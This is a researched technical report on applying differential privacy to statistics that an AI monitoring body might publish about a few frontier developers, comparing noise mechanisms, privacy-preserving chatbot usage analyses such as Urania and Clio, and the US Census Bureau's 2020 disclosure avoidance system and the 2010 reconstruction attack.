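
The Laplace mechanism's error also exceeds the theoretical minimum. With a cap of 40 and epsilon 1, the error is at least 20 about 61% of the time. A method built only to tell apart the two datasets, with totals of 100 and 60, could reduce that to 27% by publishing the correct total with probability 73% and the other total otherwise. A monitoring body can't use such a method because it doesn't know in advance which totals are possible. *Smooth Sensitivity Revisited* (Hladík and Tětek, 2024) cites a proof that the Laplace mechanism is optimal for the standard guarantee. Qiu and colleagues report that R2T's error is close to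 the smallest possible for a given dataset, and that this minimum grows in proportion to the largest contribution in the dataset. Better methods could therefore reduce the noise somewhat, but they could not make it small compared with the largest developer's contribution.

### A thousand heavy-tailed records

Adding more records may not solve the problem. In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton, Pujol and colleagues (2023) calculated the error of the Gaussian mechanism under ordinary zCDP for totals of 1,000 records, assumed to come from heavy-tailed distributions. They tested a range of caps, tail weights and values of rho. They conclude that the noise exceeded the expected total by orders of magnitude in every case, even with the best cap.

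This ratio overstates the problem because it divides the mean squared error by the expected total, and squaring makes a moderate error look very large. For example, one of the two distributions in the simulated data has an expected total of 3,000 for 1,000 records. An error of 300, or 10%, gives a squared error of 90,000 and a ratio of 30.

Taking the square root gives a fairer picture. With rho at 1 and the best cap, the noise and the average loss from capping together come to about 6% of the expected total for the lighter-tailed distribution and about 24% for the heavier-tailed one. The same calculation for the ten developers gives 23%. A thousand records can therefore be much easier to protect than ten, but this advantage disappears if the tail is heavy enough.

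Seeman and colleagues also tested caps on synthetic data modelled on *County Business Patterns*, the Census Bureau's annual statistics on American businesses. They tried three sets of caps, with employment capped at 1,000, 300 and 100 workers per establishment, and included only groups of at least 100 establishments. Under all three sets, most totals of jobs and pay had errors above 5%. They attribute the difficulty to the link between differential privacy and robustness. A statistic is robust if no single record can change it much, and a total of skewed data is not robust.

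### Medians and noise that adapts to the data

A median is much more robust than a total. The ten developers' median is 5.5, halfway between the middle two developers' 5 and 6, and it would stay there if the largest developer used 4,000 instead of 40. But this robustness does not reduce ordinary Laplace noise, whose scale depends on the worst possible dataset. If five developers had used nothing and four had used 50, the median would be 0, and adding a tenth developer at 50 would raise it to 25. The sensitivity is therefore 25, and at epsilon 1 half of the published medians would be more than 17 away from the true 5.5.

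In the actual data, adding or removing one developer can move the median only to somewhere between 5 and 6, a change of at most 0.5. This is the local sensitivity, the most that one unit can change the statistic given the data at hand. For a median it depends only on the gaps between the middle values, as *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) shows. Basing the noise on this figure leaks information, because the local sensitivity is itself confidential. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give an example with six records, four of them 0 and two of them a large number R. If the median is the lower of the two middle values, changing one record leaves it at 0, so a mechanism that scales noise to the local sensitivity adds none and publishes exactly 0. If one of the zeros becomes R, the local sensitivity jumps to R and the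 mechanism adds a lot of noise, so anyone who sees the result can easily tell the two datasets apart.

Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith proposed, avoids this leak. It considers the local sensitivity LS(D′) of every possible dataset D′, discounts it according to the number of records d(D, D′) by which D′ differs from the real data D, and takes the largest result:

SS(D) = max over D′ of LS(D′) × e^(−γ × d(D, D′)).

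The publisher fixes γ in advance. Since every dataset contributes to the maximum, one record can change the noise scale by a factor of at most e^γ. A suitable noise distribution can preserve privacy despite that change, and Hladík and Tětek designed one that keeps the full guarantee for any γ below epsilon.

For the ten developers, with figures limited to 50 and γ = 0.5, the largest term comes from removing the developer with 6. The middle value is then 5 and the next is 8, so the local sensitivity is 1.5 and the smooth sensitivity is 1.5 × e^(−0.5), or 0.91. With Hladík and Tětek's noise at epsilon 1, half of the published medians would be within 0.9 of the true value and 95% within 6.8. These errors are far smaller than with ordinary Laplace noise, but the 95% range still runs from below zero to more than twice the median.

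Another approach picks a figure at random, favouring figures that would become the median after fewer changes to the data. *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2020) proves that this inverse sensitivity mechanism beats both Laplace noise and a Laplace version of smooth sensitivity for a broad class of statistics. In the ten-developer example, however, it does worse than Hladík and Tětek's method. At epsilon 1, it would publish a median between 4 and 8 about 56% of the time, compared with 73% for theirs.

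Smooth sensitivity also needs an upper limit on each developer's figure. In a large dataset, so many records would have to change to reach the worst cases that the discount makes them negligible, but a dataset of ten records is never far from its worst case. Raising the limit from 50 to 1,000 would multiply the smooth sensitivity of the median by six, to about 5.5, even if none of the ten figures changed.

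Propose-test-release has more trouble with small datasets. As *Average-Case Averages* (2019) describes it, the publisher proposes a limit on the local sensitivity and privately tests how many records would have to change before the sensitivity exceeded that limit. If the number is large enough, the publisher uses the limit to set the noise. Otherwise it publishes nothing. The test can pass by mistake, so the method satisfies only the weaker guarantee with a small δ. Hladík and Tětek note that it needs a dataset of roughly log(1/δ)/ε records or more, and always fails on smaller ones. At epsilon 1 and δ = 10^−5, that is about 11.5 records, and there are only ten developers. A δ of 1% would lower the requirement to about five records but allow a 1% chance of breaking the epsilon limit completely.

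None of this helps with totals, because a new developer as large as the cap could always appear. The local sensitivity of a total with a cap of 50 is therefore 50 for every dataset. *Beyond Local Sensitivity via Down Sensitivity*, a post on a site run by privacy researchers, describes the same obstacle for publishing a maximum. It uses down sensitivity instead, which considers only the removal of records. The down sensitivity of the ten developers' total is 40. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) analyses a method based on this idea. The method's result falls short of the true value by at most the combined contribution of a small number of the largest records. If that number were three, the shortfall could be as much as 72 out of 100.

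A monitoring body could therefore publish a rough median at epsilon 1, but a median cannot replace the total. Multiplying the median of 5.5 by ten developers gives 55, little more than half of the actual total of 100. If the largest developer's compute grew from 40 to 400, the total would rise to 460 and the median would not change.

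## What should be hidden: a user, a training run, a developer or a state?

Differential privacy hides the contribution of a single unit of protection, which in the calculations so far was usually a developer. The monitoring body could instead choose a user, a training run, a data centre or a state. A larger unit gives stronger privacy, but its data can change a statistic by more, so hiding it requires more noise.

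### The price of each unit

At epsilon 1, the 95% range of a count is plus or minus about three times the most that one unit can add to it. If each unit adds at most one, the range is plus or minus about 3, whether the count covers twelve developers or a million users.

| Statistic | Unit hidden | Most that one unit can add | 95% range at epsilon 1 | Range relative to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
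| 1,000,000 users | User | 1 | ±3 | 0.0003% |
| 15 training runs | Training run | 1 | ±3 | 20% |
| 15 training runs | Developer | 5 | ±15 | 100% |
| 12 developers | Developer | 1 | ±3 | 25% |
| 12 developers | State | 8 | ±24 | 200% |
| 6.1 million chips | Chip | 1 | ±3 | 0.00005% |
| 6.1 million chips | Data centre | 100,000 | ±300,000 | 5% |
| 6.1 million chips | Developer | 2 million | ±6 million | 98% |

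Twelve developers made the models on Epoch AI's list. Kumar and Manning's median for the number of new models within a factor of 10 of the largest is 15. Five developers have a combined capacity of 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The limits in the third column are invented.

With an error of 3 in a count of 12 developers, readers could tell whether the number had doubled, but not whether it was 12 or 14. A breakdown into four regions would be useless, because each regional count would be about 3 and have as much noise as the total.

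Hiding one training run can conceal whether a developer trained a particular unannounced model, but it protects the developer itself much less. If a developer has five runs, group privacy covers all five together only at epsilon 5, which would let an observer go from 50% to 99.3% confidence that the developer trained anything that year. Hiding the developer at epsilon 1 widens the range from 3 to 15, which is as large as the count. The body could reduce the range to 6 by counting at most two runs per developer, but the count would then leave out any further runs. It could also publish the number of developers with at least one run, which has a range of 3 but doesn't show how many models they trained.

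### Millions of chips, a few owners

Differential privacy with one chip as the unit would not protect a developer's total in a published count of 6.1 million chips, even though the body could truthfully advertise an epsilon of 1. Five developers use all those chips, so OpenAI could still estimate Google DeepMind's total by subtraction. The noise would add an error of only about three chips, too small for readers to notice. For DeepMind's 1.58 million chips together, epsilon is 1.58 million, which gives no protection.

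Webb and colleagues reject the equivalent choice for business statistics, which would be to hide a single worker. They point out that Disneyland and Microsoft give their headcounts only to the nearest thousand, which suggests these companies need more protection than noise of a few workers would give.

Hiding the presence of a single chip is also not enough to hide a training run. Baker and colleagues limit their study of verification to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. To hide a run on 10,000 chips at epsilon 1, the body would need to publish a chip count with a range of plus or minus 30,000.

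A data centre is a more useful unit for this statistic. If it holds at most 100,000 chips, the range is 300,000, or about 5% of the total. That could hide a modest site that a developer had not announced, with a loss of accuracy most readers would accept. It would not hide the developer's whole fleet. DeepMind's chips, for example, would fill about 16 such sites, so together they would be covered only at epsilon 16.

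### Why a state is too large

A guarantee that covers whole states would have to hide whether the world total included the United States. The US share is 72%, so leaving it out would reduce a total of 100 to 28. Enough noise to hide that difference would also prevent readers from learning whether the world's compute had tripled, the kind of change they would use the total to detect.

Counts have a similar problem. If a state may host up to eight of twelve developers, the range for a count of developers is plus or minus 24. Even a count of the states that have a frontier developer would have a range of plus or minus 3, and the true number might be 3 or fewer.

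Much of this noise would protect a fact that everyone knows, such as that American companies train frontier models. A government is more likely to care about hiding a secret project or the exact size of its programme. Hiding one run or one data centre protects a secret project more directly, provided that the project is no larger than that run or data centre.

### Statistics on how people use AI

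Google has used differential privacy for statistics on conversations with AI chatbots, where the populations are large and each unit is small. In the method described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a language model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and another model converts the summary into a list of numbers so that similar conversations lie close together. A differentially private algorithm then finds the centres of the clusters. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small. It samples conversations from the remaining clusters, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a language model writes a title and description from the most frequent keywords alone. The model does not receive the conversations at this stage,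 so it cannot repeat a name or a diagnosis from them.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of conversations and compared it with a simplified version of Anthropic's Clio system that has no mathematical privacy guarantee. The private summaries covered 72% of the topics in the ordinary summaries at the loosest setting and 8% at the strictest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Adding up the steps gives a total epsilon of 17 for the loosest setting and 5 for the strictest, so even the strictest setting gave a weak guarantee.

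The other results are harder to interpret. A language model acting as judge chose the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5. The private system put one user's question about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues also tested whether a simple detector could identify if a set of 100 conversations included a sensitive one. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the ordinary system, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They ran the test only 200 times, so the gap could easily be chance.

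In a later and much larger Google study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and published all their statistics with a total epsilon of at most 0.04. They found that nearly 80% of conversations about social media trends asked for people in the image. Nobody could check the classifications against the original conversations, so the researchers treat the results as a guide to direction and rough order.

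Laplace noise for a single count at epsilon 0.04 usually falls within plus or minus 75. Noise of that size is negligible in a count of 2.1 million conversations, but it is about six times as large as a count of twelve developers. The study also drew its conversations at random, which strengthens the guarantee. If a system analyses a random 2% of conversations at epsilon 1, each conversation has an epsilon of about 0.034, because it had a 98% chance of being left out. A monitoring body could not do the same with ten developers, since a sample that missed the largest one would be worthless.

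The privacy guarantee in both Google studies covers a single conversation rather than a person. Someone who had 100 of the conversations that Tucker-Ray and colleagues could have sampled would be protected only at epsilon 4, which could raise an observer's confidence from 50% to 98%. Few people would have that many conversations about images in 90 days, but hiding a single training run has the same weakness when a developer has several.

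*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the clustering algorithm to try to avoid Urania's loss of topics. A language model extracts keywords from each conversation, and the system publishes only those whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. A language model then proposes topics from these keywords, sorts the conversations into them and repeats the process within each topic. On six public datasets, at epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10, its topic descriptions generally matched the conversations better than Urania's, especially at low epsilon. But when the noise removes every keyword, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so a sensible list of topics at epsilon 0.1 may contain little information about the data.

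*SHIP* (2026), a comparison of five methods with strict guarantees, points out that most earlier work is also limited because it publishes each attribute separately. Readers may learn how many conversations concern medicine and how many are in Spanish, but not how many Spanish conversations concern medicine.

A monitoring body might want to summarise developers' incident reports in the same way. Suppose each of ten developers contributes one keyword. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, at epsilon 1 and a δ of one in a million, a keyword's noisy count must exceed 14. If all ten developers reported the same problem, its keyword would pass only about 0.5% of the time. Raising δ to 1% would lower the threshold to 4. A keyword from all ten developers would then always pass, and a keyword from five would pass 73% of the time. But a keyword that only one developer used would have almost a 1% chance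 of being published.

### Minimum group sizes

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, protects conversations with several practical safeguards. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set of questions about it, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The system groups similar answers, discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and has Claude describe the rest. It adds no noise. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside research teams each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only the group descriptions and counts.

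A minimum group size does not always hide a small group. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration. The system withholds the figure for high frustration, but anyone can subtract to find that it is one conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That is reasonable when the conversation could belong to any of millions of users. If the statistics instead covered ten developers, and the withheld figure was how many had a serious incident, the same subtraction could be enough to identify one.

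Anthropic also commissioned an audit from privacy researchers at Imperial College London. In two weeks, they could not identify any user from the published data. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. An outside study, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and extracted the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible on its real service but too difficult to be worth the effort, while Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

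The disagreement is about what an attacker can do in practice, a question that differential privacy does not require anyone to settle. A monitoring body would find it harder than Anthropic to dismiss a determined attacker, because its attackers could be states. Its population is also too small for Clio's main safeguard, a minimum number of contributors. With ten developers, a minimum of 50 would rule out every statistic, while a minimum of three would allow the exact total of 100, which rivals could attack by subtraction. *Clio* (2024) also acknowledges that a summary could reveal sensitive facts about a community without revealing anything specific to one member. For a monitoring body, that community could be the developers of a single state.

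### Twenty quarters of the same count

Suppose the body publishes the number of developers above a threshold every quarter for five years and wants each developer to have a total epsilon of 1. Under simple composition, each of the twenty counts gets an epsilon of 0.05, so the noise has scale 20. Each count then has a range of plus or minus 60, and a true count of 12 could appear as anything from −48 to 72.

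Gaussian noise does much better. For one count at μ = 1, the standard deviation is 1 and the 95% range is about plus or minus 2. With independent noise on twenty counts and the same total μ, the standard deviation rises to the square root of 20, or about 4.5, and the range to plus or minus 8.8. As Webb and colleagues explain, this accounting also lets a publisher choose each new statistic, and its share of the privacy budget, after seeing the earlier results. The guarantee differs slightly from epsilon 1 but is similar in strength.

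If the body promised epsilon 1 for each quarter separately, every range would stay at 3. But the unit would be one developer's data for one quarter, and a developer that appeared in all twenty quarters would have a total epsilon of 20. If the true count stayed at 12 throughout, anyone could average the twenty published figures, round the result, and get the right count nearly nine times out of ten.

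Reusing the same noise in every release would stop readers from averaging it away, but it would expose every change in the true count. If the published figure stayed at 14 for a year and then rose to 15, readers would know that the true count had risen by exactly one. If a company had just announced its first large model, they would suspect it was the one added.

### Noise for a running total

Methods for continual release reduce the noise by using the structure of the series. They work best when each unit can enter the data only once. An example is a running count of developers that have ever passed a fixed threshold, since each developer is added only in the quarter when it first passes.

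The body could add noise to each quarter's count of new developers, then add up the noisy counts to get the total. Each developer affects only one quarterly count, so each count can use the whole privacy budget, but the errors accumulate in the total. The binary tree mechanism limits this by also publishing noisy counts for blocks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 quarters. The total after twenty quarters is then the sum of a block of 16 and a block of 4, with two errors instead of twenty. However, each developer appears in up to five counts, so each count needs more noise.

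A newer method, matrix factorisation, makes the errors in different quarters partly cancel. In one version, the noise in each quarter is a new random draw plus half the previous quarter's draw, three-eighths of the one before that, and so on with shrinking weights. The table compares the methods for a total μ of 1 over twenty quarters.

| Method | 95% range, quarter 1 | Quarter 10 | Quarter 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
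| Separate noise on each running total | ±8.8 | ±8.8 | ±8.8 |
| Noise on new developers, then added up | ±2.0 | ±6.2 | ±8.8 |
| Binary tree | ±4.4 | ±6.2 | ±6.2 |
| Matrix factorisation | ±2.8 | ±3.7 | ±4.0 |

The binary tree is not always better than adding up the quarterly figures. In quarter 15, it needs four blocks and its range is also 8.8. Its advantage grows with the length of the series, and twenty quarters is short. Matrix factorisation halves the final range and reduces the range for the change from one quarter to the next even more, from 12.4 to about 3.1. Readers could then notice if five developers passed the threshold in one quarter, but they could not be sure whether a single developer had.

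Summaries of conversations are harder to update in this way because new topics keep appearing. Liu et al. and Cohen et al. leave this problem open. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported studies that follow users over time.

Correlated noise narrows the range less for the number of developers that had an incident in each quarter, because one developer could have an incident in all twenty quarters. The body could add the same random draw to all twenty counts, plus a separate draw to each. The shared draw helps to hide a developer that raises every count at once, so the separate draws can be smaller, and the range for each quarter falls from 8.8 to about 5.4. This works when the guarantee hides whether a developer is in the data, because removing a developer can only lower the counts. The body could also publish less often. Five annual counts protected in the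 same way, with the same total μ, would each have a range of about 3.2, but readers might have to wait a year to learn that incidents had become more common.

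## Why and how did the US Census Bureau use differential privacy in 2020?

The 2020 US census is one of the largest uses of differential privacy so far. States use the Census Bureau's counts to draw voting districts, and the federal government uses them to distribute at least $675 billion a year. The census law, Title 13 of the US Code, forbids the Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify a particular person's answers. The Bureau's use of differential privacy was controversial, and a Commerce Department order of June 4, 2026 now bars it from adding noise, as Johnson and Bowen explain in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*.

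### Record swapping

From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected its census tables mainly by record swapping. Before making the tables, it exchanged the locations of some households, especially those that stood out from their neighbours. A reader who found one Asian family in a block could not be sure that the family lived there. The Bureau kept the details secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection, so researchers could not account for the errors that swapping caused.

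In 2010, the swapped file still matched the original on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity for 96% of people, and for 74% of people in blocks with fewer than ten residents. The Bureau considered the swapped file too revealing to publish. It released individual records for only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables for single census blocks, some with only one resident, because it assumed that combining people's records into totals protected them enough.

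The Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not be enough for 2020, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* reports that officials pointed to faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data. The Bureau also attacked its own 2010 tables to find out what they revealed.

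### Rebuilding the 2010 records

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of this attack. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist and led its move to differential privacy, and all his co-authors worked for the Bureau or its contractors.

The reconstruction began with 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census. Each count in a table is a sum over unknown records, so the tables for a block form a system of equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Commercial software searched for a list of people that would produce exactly the published counts. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, can be solved without software, because one table shows a single White resident, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic.

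The census tables for a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, show 16 residents, 12 Black and 4 White, none of them Hispanic. They also give the number of men and women of each race in each age group. Only one list of 16 people fits all these counts, so anyone who knows the man in his late sixties who lived there can learn that the census recorded him as White.

Next, they calculated how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. Seventy percent of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. Nationwide, at most 20% of the records could differ between solutions, and only in race, ethnicity or exact age within an age group. An attacker can do this calculation using only the public tables.

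The reconstructed records had no names, so the last step was to link them to a file that did. The researchers matched block, sex and age, and copied the reconstructed race and ethnicity to the named person. They then checked the result against the confidential census answers. They tried this with two files:

- With commercial data bought around 2010, they linked 166 million people, or 58% of the file. The race and ethnicity were right, for a person whom the file placed correctly, in 68 million cases. That is 41% of the links.
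- With names, addresses, sexes and ages taken from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent data, they linked 268 million people, or 97%. They were right about 209 million, or 78% of the links.

Before any linking, 92% of the reconstructed records agreed with the original census answers when age was grouped, and 47% agreed when age was exact.

### How many matches were luck?

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, two population researchers, replied in 2022 that many of these matches would arise by chance. Suppose a block has 100 residents, each with a sex and age drawn at random from 160 equally common combinations. A randomly invented person would match the sex and age of at least one resident 47% of the time, without using any census table. Matching race as well adds little difficulty, because most people live among neighbours of the same race.

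Abowd, Adams and colleagues object that Ruggles and Van Riper let several invented people match the same resident. If each resident could be matched only once, 100 invented people in this block would still produce about 38 matches.

The Bureau concedes that guessing works about as well as the attack for the country as a whole. Its main answer concerns people whose race is not the most common one in their block, because a guesser who assigns everyone the most common race will always be wrong about them. The researchers therefore looked at these people in blocks with only one solution, and kept those who were also the only resident of their sex and age group. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it linked.

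| Method | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, census-quality file | People who stand out, commercial file | People who stand out, census-quality file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41% | 78% | 95% | 95% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 46% | 77% | 3% | 3% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 40% | 66% | 21% | 20% |

The last two columns are good evidence that the tables revealed individual answers. If the person who stood out had not filled in the form, the tables would have contained no trace of their combination of answers for the attacker to find. The first two columns support Ruggles and Van Riper, since the national totals are weak evidence of how much the tables leaked.

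The group at risk was also smaller than the national totals suggest. Of the 3.4 million such people, the attack was correct for 2.3 million with census-quality data and 560,000 with commercial data. The 95% figure for commercial data counts only people whom the file placed in the right block, about 37% of its records. A real attacker would have had no easy way to tell which records those were.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, separately objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and each assigns different identities. The calculation of how far solutions can differ largely answers this objection for the 97 million people in blocks with one solution, but is a weaker answer for the rest.

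Many people would not mind a stranger learning their race, but Abowd, Adams and colleagues argue that the same method could also reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. They did not test whether it could.

### The alternatives

The Bureau could have withheld risky figures, as it did in 1980, but the 1980 rules would have suppressed up to 88% of the block-level tables that states need for drawing districts. It could also have swapped more households. When the researchers swapped half of all homes in the 2010 data, the attack was still correct for more than three-quarters of the people who stood out, and most statistics were much less accurate than under the 2020 system. With the 2020 system, the attack was correct for 22% of them, roughly as often as proportional guessing. The comparison covers only this attack, and the Bureau was evaluating its own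 system.

### The TopDown Algorithm

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used for the redistricting data, the tables that states use to draw voting districts. The method adds noise in a measurement stage, then turns the noisy figures into a consistent set of records in an estimation stage.

In the first stage, the algorithm counts people at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. In every area, it sorts them into 2,016 categories by type of housing, voting age, Hispanic origin and race. It also makes simpler counts, such as total population. It then adds to each count whole-number noise from a discrete version of the bell curve. Each person is counted at all six levels, so the privacy losses add up. The Bureau therefore has to divide a fixed rho among the levels and then among the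 counts at each level.

The second stage starts with the nation. The algorithm finds the non-negative figures that are closest to the noisy counts, giving more weight to counts with less noise, and rounds them to whole numbers. It then keeps the national figures fixed and repeats the process for the states, whose figures must add up to the national ones, and so on down to the blocks. The result is a file with one artificial record for each person, which the Bureau's existing software uses to make the tables. That software cannot handle negative or fractional counts, which is one reason the algorithm removes them.

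Suppose the algorithm has fixed a block group at 100 people, and its three blocks have noisy counts of 72, 34 and −4. The closest non-negative figures that add up to 100 are 69, 31 and 0. Raising the −4 to 0 adds four people and brings the total to 106, so the other two blocks each lose three.

Working from the top down makes the counts for large areas more accurate. If the Bureau added noise only to block counts and summed them, the errors would accumulate in every county and state total. The table shows how the Bureau divided the rho for data on persons, and the average error in total population when it ran the final settings on 2010 data.

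| Level | Share of rho in the April 2021 test | Final share of rho | Average error in total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 3% | 0 |
| State | 15% | 35% | 0 |
| County | 8% | 11% | 1.8 |
| Tract | 5% | 17% | 1.9 |
| Block group | 17% | 31% | 16.0 |
| Block | 51% | 4% | 4.9 |

The states' share is large even though their total populations have no noise. Of that share, 92% went to total-population counts that separate American Indian and Alaska Native areas from the rest of each state. These areas often cross county lines, so their counts would otherwise have been less accurate.

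### Figures published exactly

The Bureau published three kinds of figures without noise:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number of occupied group quarters of each type in each block, such as prisons, nursing homes and student dormitories.

The Bureau added no noise to the total population of each state, because these totals decide how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, which the Constitution bases on an "actual Enumeration". It also added none to the numbers of housing units and group quarters, such as prisons, in each census block. Those numbers were already largely public, because local governments help the Bureau check its list of addresses. The Bureau did add noise to the number of people living in a prison or a house.

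An exact figure has infinite privacy loss under the definition, so the Bureau left exact figures out of its calculation of total privacy loss. The total population is one of these figures, so neighbouring datasets must contain the same number of people and differ in one person's answers. The guarantee therefore limits what the noisy figures reveal about those answers. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the algorithm's effect on redistricting, describes the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees as poorly understood.

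### How the Bureau chose the privacy parameters

The Bureau could not tune the system on the 2020 answers, because the settings would have revealed something about those answers. It used the 2010 census instead and published a series of test releases from October 2019. The first two had a total epsilon of 6. The next two, in September and November 2020, used Gaussian noise and a rho of 0.1885.

Between December 2020 and April 2021, Census Bureau staff searched for the smallest rho that would make the data accurate enough for redistricting. In places with at least 500 people, they wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to be within 5 percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time. They first found the rho that each geographic level needed to meet this target when the other levels had no noise. Then they combined the levels one at a time from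 the top and raised rho until the results met the target again, which gave a total rho of 1.095.

Demographers inside and outside the Bureau then asked for better accuracy in other statistics. A committee of senior officials approved a final total rho of 2.63, with 2.56 for persons and 0.07 for housing units. At these settings, places with as few as 200 to 249 people met the redistricting target. The committee had generally asked for the least privacy loss that would achieve a given accuracy, and nobody had set an upper limit on that loss beforehand, so the accuracy goals determined the final rho.

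Published accounts often give the result as an epsilon of 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing units. Epsilon depends here on the small constant δ, which the Bureau set at 10^−10 for its public summaries. The standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

This formula reproduces the epsilon of 11.14 that Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues give for the April test. For the final settings, it gives 17.9 for persons, 2.6 for housing units and 18.2 for both together. The lower figures of 17.14 and 2.47 may come from a tighter conversion.

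An epsilon of 17 puts almost no limit on how much the odds can change, but it understates the protection that Gaussian noise gives. A rho of 2.56 corresponds to a μ of 2.26, which is still weak protection. An observer who knew everyone else's answers and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm could distinguish one possible record for a person from another at most 73% of the time.

The guarantee is stronger for a person's exact location. If an observer knows the block group that the algorithm used and wants to find the block, only the block-level noise matters. Block-level rho fell from 0.53 in the April test to 0.10 in the final version, even though total rho more than doubled. As a result, the observer could tell two blocks apart at most 12% of the time, down from 27%. These limits don't account for the figures published exactly, and later tables from the same census would add to the privacy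 loss.

### Errors from noise and errors from adjustment

The noise has a known distribution and an average of zero, whatever the data contain. For a county's total population, the final settings imply noise with an average size of 1.7 people, up or down. The average error after adjustment was 1.8 people, so nearly all of it came from the noise.

The adjustment has more effect in blocks, where most of the 2,016 categories are empty. The noise on each category has a standard deviation of about 3. If the Bureau had only changed every negative count to zero, it would have added about 2,500 imaginary people to an empty block. Forcing the block counts to add up to the block group's count removes nearly all of them. The average error in a block's population was 4.9, much smaller than one would expect from the raw noise.

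Requiring counts to be zero or more introduces bias. Blocks that had housing but no people received an average of 2.7 people each, and larger blocks tended to lose people to compensate. Unlike the noise, these errors depend on the confidential data, and no simple formula describes them. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues call controlling them the hardest part of building the system. In an earlier version, raising rho sometimes made the results worse, because rounding thousands of small categories could shift their sum. The Bureau corrected this by making the rounding step preserve the larger sums as well.

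The Census Bureau also estimated large totals before detailed categories, and reported that these extra steps consistently reduced errors. But its own experiment showed almost no difference at the final settings. The average error for counties was 1.75 with the extra steps and 1.73 without them.

The error of 16 people in block groups has another cause. The algorithm used its own block groups instead of the official ones to improve the figures for towns, so the Bureau had to assemble the official groups from smaller pieces, each with its own error.

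### A census and ten developers

The Bureau divided its rho among billions of counts, yet its published county populations were wrong by only about two people, because each person adds only one to a count. A monitoring body could do much worse even if it used the same rho of 2.56 on a single number. The 95% range would be about plus or minus 1 for the number of frontier developers, which is useful, but plus or minus 43 for the ten developers' total training compute if the true total were 100 and each developer's contribution were capped at 50. Publishing that total exactly would also be riskier than publishing exact state populations was for the Bureau. Each state has hundreds of thousands of residents, but with only ten developers, rivals could subtract the figures they know from the total to learn about the others.

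## What did the dispute over the 2020 Census show about accuracy and disclosure?

The Census Bureau tested its 2020 system against confidential census answers, so outside researchers who doubted the results had to find other ways to measure the error. A state government and a political group went to court. Most of the serious argument concerned local figures. The state populations used to divide seats in Congress among the states had no noise added, so differential privacy could not have moved a seat from one state to another.

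### Drawing districts from noisy counts

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, tested what would happen if mapmakers used the new data without allowing for the noise. They worked with the April 2021 test release, for which the Bureau ran the 2010 census through its TopDown Algorithm at two levels of noise. Their cases covered congressional, state legislative and school board districts in seven states, and software drew between 10,000 and 200,000 realistic maps for each case. They compared the results with those from the counts the Bureau had published in 2010.

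The average voting precinct gained or lost 18 people, about 1% of its population, at the lower noise level and 33 people at the higher level. These errors matter because most states draw congressional districts whose populations differ by at most one person, and the Supreme Court has required states to justify even differences smaller than the expected error of the census.

Pennsylvania had 9,256 precincts and 18 congressional districts, or about 514 precincts per district. If the precinct errors were independent and averaged 18 people, a district's error would average about 18 × √514, or 400 people out of some 700,000. That is less than 0.1%, but hundreds of times the one-person tolerance. The true error should be smaller because TopDown fixes each county's total before dividing the county up, so errors within a whole county largely cancel. But even an error of a few dozen people would exceed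 the tolerance. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the noise made it impossible to comply accurately with the courts' current standard.

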